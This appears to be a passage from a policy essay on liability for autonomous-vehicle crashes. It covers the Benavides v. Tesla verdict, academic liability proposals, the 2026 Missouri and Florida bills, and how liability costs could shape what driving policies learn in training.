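| Who may have to pay afterwards | The operator, developer or car maker | The insurer can pursue the operator, developer or car maker | The manufacturer, or the technical supervisor if careless | The car maker, software developer or importer |
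| What she must prove | Negligence, or a product defect that caused the injury | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the car's operation injured her | A defect, damage and a causal link, with presumptions to help her |
| Effect of the assistant's mistake | Usually makes the employer liable | Doesn't reduce what the insurer owes her | Doesn't reduce what the keeper owes her | Doesn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes her |
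| What is in force | State law; no federal liability law | The insurance rule, for officially recognised vehicles only; the full 2024 system is unfinished | Keeper liability and the 2021 law on autonomous driving | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

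## How should liability be divided, and how would the rule change what cars learn?

For the woman with the broken leg, these legal systems differ mainly in how hard it is to get compensation. They also differ in how much her injury costs the company that trained the taxi. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to train cars that cause fewer of them.

### What a precaution is worth to the developer

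Suppose a developer could train its cars to slow down wherever a parked vehicle hides part of a crosswalk. Per car each year, slower trips would cost the developer $50 in lost fares and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians from $300 to $200. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $100 of harm for $50. The table shows what the developer would pay under three rules.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Does the developer adopt it? |
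|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $300 | $250 | Yes |
| It pays only if negligent, and already meets the standard | $0 | $50 | No |
| It pays 33% of the harm | $99 | $116 | No |

A developer that pays for a fixed share of the harm gains from this precaution only if its share is more than half. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury made Tesla responsible for 33% of the compensation.

A well-informed court might change the result under negligence. American judges often treat it as careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. By that test, the developer is negligent until its cars slow down. But a court can apply the test only if it knows that the precaution exists. It can see that a car passed a van at 30 miles an hour, but not that a different weight in the reward function would have slowed the whole fleet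 for $50 a car. If the court asks only whether a careful human driver would have slowed down, and decides that one wouldn't have, the developer owes nothing whether or not its cars slow down.

Negligence also doesn't depend on how much a car drives. A taxi that circles past a school while it waits for its next passenger adds some risk even if it drives faultlessly. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability makes people pay for the risk of such extra activity, whereas negligence doesn't. A strictly liable taxi company would have a reason to park the car instead.

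A developer could set the collision penalty in training to the damages it expects to pay. Slowing down for the van takes about two seconds. If an hour of delay costs the company $20, those seconds cost 1.1 cents. Suppose that slowing down removes a 1 in 10 million chance of a $200,000 injury, or 2 cents of expected harm. A developer that pays for all harm would train its cars to slow down. One that pays for a third of it would save only 0.7 cents by slowing down, so its cars would learn to hold their speed.

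The reward functions that researchers have published don't contain legal costs, so those costs are more likely to affect a car's training indirectly. An insurer might raise the premium after several similar claims, or managers might tell engineers to work on the crashes that cost the most. This can take years. The crash in Benavides happened in April 2019, and Tesla was still fighting the verdict in November 2026.

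A developer also pays too little for the harm it causes if many injured people never get paid. If only half of them recover their losses, a developer that is legally liable for all the harm expects to pay for half of it, and the $50 precaution only breaks even. Punitive damages can make up the difference. In Benavides, they bring Tesla's total bill to about $243 million, or 188% of the victims' losses. If punitive damages were limited to three times the compensation Tesla owes, as it wants under Florida law, the bill would be 132% of the losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the Constitution may allow punitive damages no greater than that compensation, which would make the bill 66%. All three amounts would make the precaution profitable if every injury led to such a verdict, but only the largest would if one in three did. Juries award punitive damages for especially bad conduct,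 which most crashes don't involve, so these awards make up for unpaid losses very unevenly.

### Four proposals

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that manufacturers should pay for injuries that arise from the operation of highly automated cars, whether or not anyone was careless. Once such cars made up a quarter of registered vehicles, a fund financed by their manufacturers would replace most injury lawsuits. Abraham and Rabin reason that looking for a careless driver makes little sense when nobody is driving, that arguing about software defects is slow and expensive, and that the manufacturer is best placed to make the cars safer.

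In the example, the developer would adopt the precaution if its contributions to the fund depended on the injuries its own cars caused. If the fund instead charged manufacturers by the number of cars they had on the road, a company with a tenth of the market would keep only $10 of the $100 saving and would not adopt it. Someone would also have to decide which injuries arise from a car's operation, such as whether they include those of a cyclist who rides into a correctly stopped taxi.

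Shavell proposed in 2020 that strictly liable parties should pay damages to the state instead of to victims. His reason is that each party should have the whole loss from an accident at stake, because either might have prevented all of it. For example, two self-driving taxis from different companies might collide, with each company losing $100. If the companies compensate each other, the payments cancel out and each has only $100 at stake. If each pays the state for the other's loss, each bears the full $200.

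This is a very good incentive, but the injured woman would get nothing from the taxi company and would have to rely on her own insurance or public support. She would also have less reason to report the crash or help prove what happened, so the state would need another way to find out.

Mark Geistfeld, also a law professor, argued in 2017 that existing product liability law can handle most of the problem. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the fleet's record shows how safe the design is. Geistfeld thinks a manufacturer should not be liable merely because a properly working car crashes, provided that testing shows the cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the manufacturer tells buyers what it costs to insure the remaining risk. It would still be liable for malfunctions. This gives manufacturers a predictable standard, and the insurance premium gives buyers a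 reason to choose safer cars.

The premium could lead the developer to adopt the $50 precaution, since buyers would save up to $100 a year on insurance. But the premium will include harm to pedestrians only if some rule makes the owner pay for it, so that risk is left out if neither the owner nor the manufacturer is liable when a well-tested car hits a pedestrian. A car that is twice as safe on average could also still put one group at higher risk.

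Widen and Koopman would treat the automated driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove worse than a careful human would have, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence. The woman would only have to show that a careful person would not have pulled away from the crosswalk, and would not need to find a flaw in a neural network. Courts already apply this test to ordinary crashes.

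The weakness of this standard is that it requires only human ability. A car with lidar may be able to avoid a collision that no human driver could, but its developer would not be liable for failing to use that advantage. The developer in the example would adopt the precaution only if a careful human driver would also have slowed down.

Strict liability seems the better rule for injuries to people outside the car, because it rewards precautions that a court would never discover. The computer-driver rule, a version of which Missouri nearly tried, would be easier to introduce, since it changes very little except who pays.

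### The bills in Missouri and Florida

The Missouri House's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208* would have treated an automated driving system as a driver for civil liability. Courts would have judged its driving against that of "a careful and prudent driver" in similar circumstances. An earlier committee version had no such clause. According to the House's summary, witnesses at the hearing were concerned that car insurers would need to base their calculations on product liability instead of negligence. The new clause would have let insurers keep using negligence.

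Unlike Widen and Koopman's idea, the bill made the owner of a fully autonomous vehicle responsible for the system's mistakes. This makes little difference for a company like Waymo, which is both developer and operator. But a family that bought a driverless car would have been responsible for the mistakes of software it could neither inspect nor change, and would have had to sue the manufacturer to get its money back.

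The House passed the bill by 96 votes to 48 on 12 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Missouri House Bill 2069* (2026). The Senate did not bring it to a final vote before the session ended, as Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks* reports.

Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony from an American free-market think tank, opposed the liability clause. It argued that judges can adapt existing law, that there is no evidence yet that this law is inadequate, and that legislators should wait until real cases reveal a gap. The owner clause shows what can go wrong when legislators don't wait. But if they do wait, the first few victims have to pay for the lawsuits that reveal the gap.

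Florida considered a bill that would have protected developers far more. Under the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), nobody could have held a manufacturer or developer liable for the design or performance of a driving system, or for failing to warn about it, without "clear and convincing evidence" of one of four things:

- a known manufacturing defect in a piece of hardware directly caused the harm
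- the system broke a federal safety standard for such systems
- the system was operating outside the conditions it was designed for
- the company committed fraud or deliberately hid a known defect that put the victim at unreasonable risk

Most claims about a learned driving policy would have failed. A policy that pulls away from a blocked crosswalk has no hardware defect, and Land Line reports that self-driving vehicles still have no clear nationwide safety standards. The third exception did not apply to level 2 systems, so it would not have helped the victims in Benavides, although Tesla warned in its own instructions against using Autopilot on that kind of road.

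The fourth exception would have created a particularly bad incentive. A developer that simulated the crosswalk a thousand times and found a weakness would have a known defect that it had to fix or disclose, while one that never ran the test would have no such duty. Rules for cars that learn should reward developers for looking for such weaknesses.

The bill died in the Florida Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), as introduced in February, would have limited compensation for losses such as pain and given manufacturers a defence if they met certain state-of-the-art standards.

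### Does liability discourage safer cars?

Supporters of such bills argue that liability slows technology that saves lives. Tesla made the same argument in August 2025 when it asked the trial court to overturn the Benavides verdict. It said the verdict would "chill innovation, harm road safety", according to Fortune (2025).

In its brief to the appeals court, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs argued that because this car had Autopilot, it needed a camera to watch the driver and software to limit where drivers could use automation. They did not argue that every car sold in 2019 needed these features. The Chamber concludes that Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, even though driver assistance could save thousands of lives.

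The Chamber also argues that jurors judge old designs by newer ones. The three-point seat belt, for example, was invented in 1959, and by 1968 the United States required seat belts in new cars. A juror in 1970 might easily have thought a 1960 car was defective because it lacked one. Florida's rule that jurors must use the standards of the year of manufacture may be hard to follow once a feature has become common.

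The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued in a brief supporting Tesla that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A manufacturers' association added that the verdict would punish car makers for failing to prevent drivers' recklessness (Kang, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability encourages innovation because it gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026).

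The plaintiffs' lawyers are right about precautions like the one in the example, because a developer invents them only if it pays for the harm. The Chamber is also right that there is an imbalance. When a driver looking for a phone kills someone, the manufacturer normally pays nothing if the car is an ordinary one, but may pay a third if the car has Autopilot.

A fair rule would charge the company for the harm Autopilot adds. If drivers look for their phones more often because Autopilot is on, Autopilot partly causes the extra crashes, and a longer lockout for inattentive drivers might prevent some of them. If Autopilot also prevents other crashes, the company gets no credit for those in court, because prevented crashes don't lead to lawsuits. A jury that hears about one crash can hardly estimate how many crashes Autopilot adds or prevents.

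The best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from other industries, and it supports both sides. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with moderate liability costs spent more on product research, and only those with very high costs spent less. In a 2022 paper, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied companies that supplied materials for medical implants and faced a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits around 1990. They found that patents for new implants then fell sharply. The implant makers suffered because their suppliers became afraid to sell to them. Something similar could happen to a self-driving company whose sensor supplier feared a $243 million verdict. This is a reason to make one company liable to the victim and let it settle the supplier's share by contract.

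The evidence on self-driving cars comes mostly from models. Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley (2020) modelled a lawmaker, a manufacturer and human drivers who all respond to one another. In their simulations, human drivers could become less careful when self-driving cars made the roads safer, and a well-chosen liability rule could limit this. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that always making the developer pay may also change how people drive around its cars.

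Large awards are also meant to offset the chance that a company escapes liability because nobody discovers what its car did. Electrek reports that the trial judge in Benavides sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### When operators and supervisors should pay

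Someone other than the developer should bear part of the cost if they could have prevented the harm, could have foreseen it, and can pay for it or insure against it.

A separate taxi operator passes all three tests for some crashes. It decides where and when the cars run, cleans the cameras and hires the remote assistants. If a car hits someone because the operator ignored a dirty camera for a week, the operator should bear most of the cost. The operator can't change the driving policy, so it shouldn't pay for a bad prediction. An owner of a driverless car has even less control and should normally pay only for failures such as refusing a safety update.

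Liability is harder to divide when a driver supervises a level 2 system. George McGee could have prevented the crash in Key Largo by watching the road, and he must have known that looking for a phone was dangerous. But the developer in the example adopts the precaution only if it bears at least half of the liability. When a court assigns two thirds to the driver, the developer has too little incentive to adopt a precaution that would protect people against a predictable human lapse.

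It would be better for the developer to pay the victim in full when a design flaw contributed to such a lapse, then recover the driver's share from the driver or their insurer if it can. The driver would still have a reason to stay attentive, because they could get hurt, lose their licence or go to prison. Widen and Koopman would also protect a human driver from blame for a set time after the car asks them to take over, which seems right given how long people need to understand what is happening.

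Employed supervisors mostly fail the third test. An assistant earning $40,000 a year would need five years' pay to cover the woman's $200,000 loss. Supervisors also have only partial control, since the company chooses the question they are asked, the picture they see and the number of other cars waiting. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' careless mistakes, but this doesn't always protect the employee. In a 1957 English case, Lister v Romford Ice, a lorry driver had accidentally injured his father at work. The employer's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the driver.

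An indemnity, a promise by the employer to cover claims against its staff, prevents this. California already requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they suffer doing their jobs. A rule for remote assistance should also cover people who work for contractors or in other countries, and should exclude only deliberate harm. Even a test driver who watches television should not have to pay the victim's family, because the employer can check the camera and the driver almost certainly can't pay. An indemnity doesn't cover prison or probation, so it would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez from prosecution.

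A company that pays for every wrong answer has good reasons to hire enough assistants, train them, check their work and dismiss the careless ones. This weakens the objection that people who don't pay for their mistakes will make more of them.

### Companies that offer to pay

Companies can take on liability without a new law. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that Waymo does this by acting as the legal operator wherever its cars run, even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet.

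Mercedes-Benz seemed to make a similar promise in 2022, when its executives told the magazine Road & Track that it would accept legal responsibility for its level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Koopman concluded in 2023 that Mercedes had accepted only liability for product defects, which the law already imposes on it. The company's American subscription terms from March 2024 keep the driver responsible as a "fallback-ready user", make the customer's insurance pay first and limit claims for negligence. Changing Lanes had praised Mercedes before reading the contract.

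Changing Lanes argues that willingness to accept liability is an easy way to tell which companies trust their own cars. It proposes that states issue permits only to companies that accept all liability for crashes that happen under the system's control. Texas's new permit rules, which took effect in May 2026, did not include this condition.

A company's willingness to pay is a weaker signal of its car's quality than this suggests. A rich company can accept liability for a mediocre car, while a small company with an excellent one may not find an insurer. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised a similar worry about strict manufacturer liability in a 2012 law review article. Changing Lanes replies that a known obligation is easier to insure than the chance of a huge verdict. It cites law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who observed that people in 1993 expected technologies like adaptive cruise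 control to be uninsurable without legal limits on liability. Manufacturers later sold them without those limits.

A company that says "We accept liability" may mean that it will pay for every injury its cars cause, or only that it won't blame the passenger if a court finds the software negligent. The woman at the crosswalk needs the first kind of promise, in a form she can enforce, from a company with enough insurance. If the company has no assets beyond Arizona's minimum insurance, which covers an eighth of her loss, even full liability would give it little reason to take the $50 precaution.

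### What a price leaves out

A developer usually has nothing to pay when nobody is hurt. Waymo cars in Austin put children at risk by passing stopped school buses, but they injured no one, so the violations led to no compensation claims that could have changed the cars' training. Even serious injuries can cost a large developer relatively little. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, paid an injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, when its operating losses over eight years had exceeded $10 billion. Changing Lanes argues that a lack of candour with California's regulator did the company far more damage.

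Liability also doesn't determine whose risk a developer may increase. Suppose a change in lane position reduces the expected harm to passengers by $150 per car a year and increases the expected harm to pedestrians by $100. A developer that pays for harm to both groups saves $50 per car a year, and strict liability gives it no reason to avoid the change as long as it compensates the pedestrians. If the extra risk to pedestrians is unacceptable, a regulator has to prohibit it.

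Courts also usually award more for the lost earnings of a surgeon than for those of a cleaner or a retired person. A reward function built from expected damages could therefore teach a fleet to take more care in rich districts than in poor ones. Limits on compensation for pain, like the one proposed in Utah, would widen the gap in damages, because children and retired people have few lost earnings to claim. Developers should use the same value for everyone's life and health in training, whatever courts award.

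Strict liability may make a safer car more expensive to run than a dangerous one. Suppose a human-driven car causes $1,000 of harm a year, but its insurer pays only $300, because the driver's cover is low and some victims can't prove negligence. A self-driving car that causes 40% less harm causes $600 of harm, and under strict liability its developer pays for all of it. The safer car's legal bill is twice as high, partly for crashes that a human driver would also have had.

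A much safer car doesn't have this problem. Reason Foundation cites research by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. If the harm fell by the same proportion, Waymo's bill in this example would be $80. For a newcomer whose cars are only somewhat safer than human drivers, the fairer remedy is to make human drivers carry enough insurance to cover the harm they cause. Reducing the newcomer's liability to 33% would lower its bill to about $200, but the newcomer would then have no reason to spend $50 on slowing down for the van.
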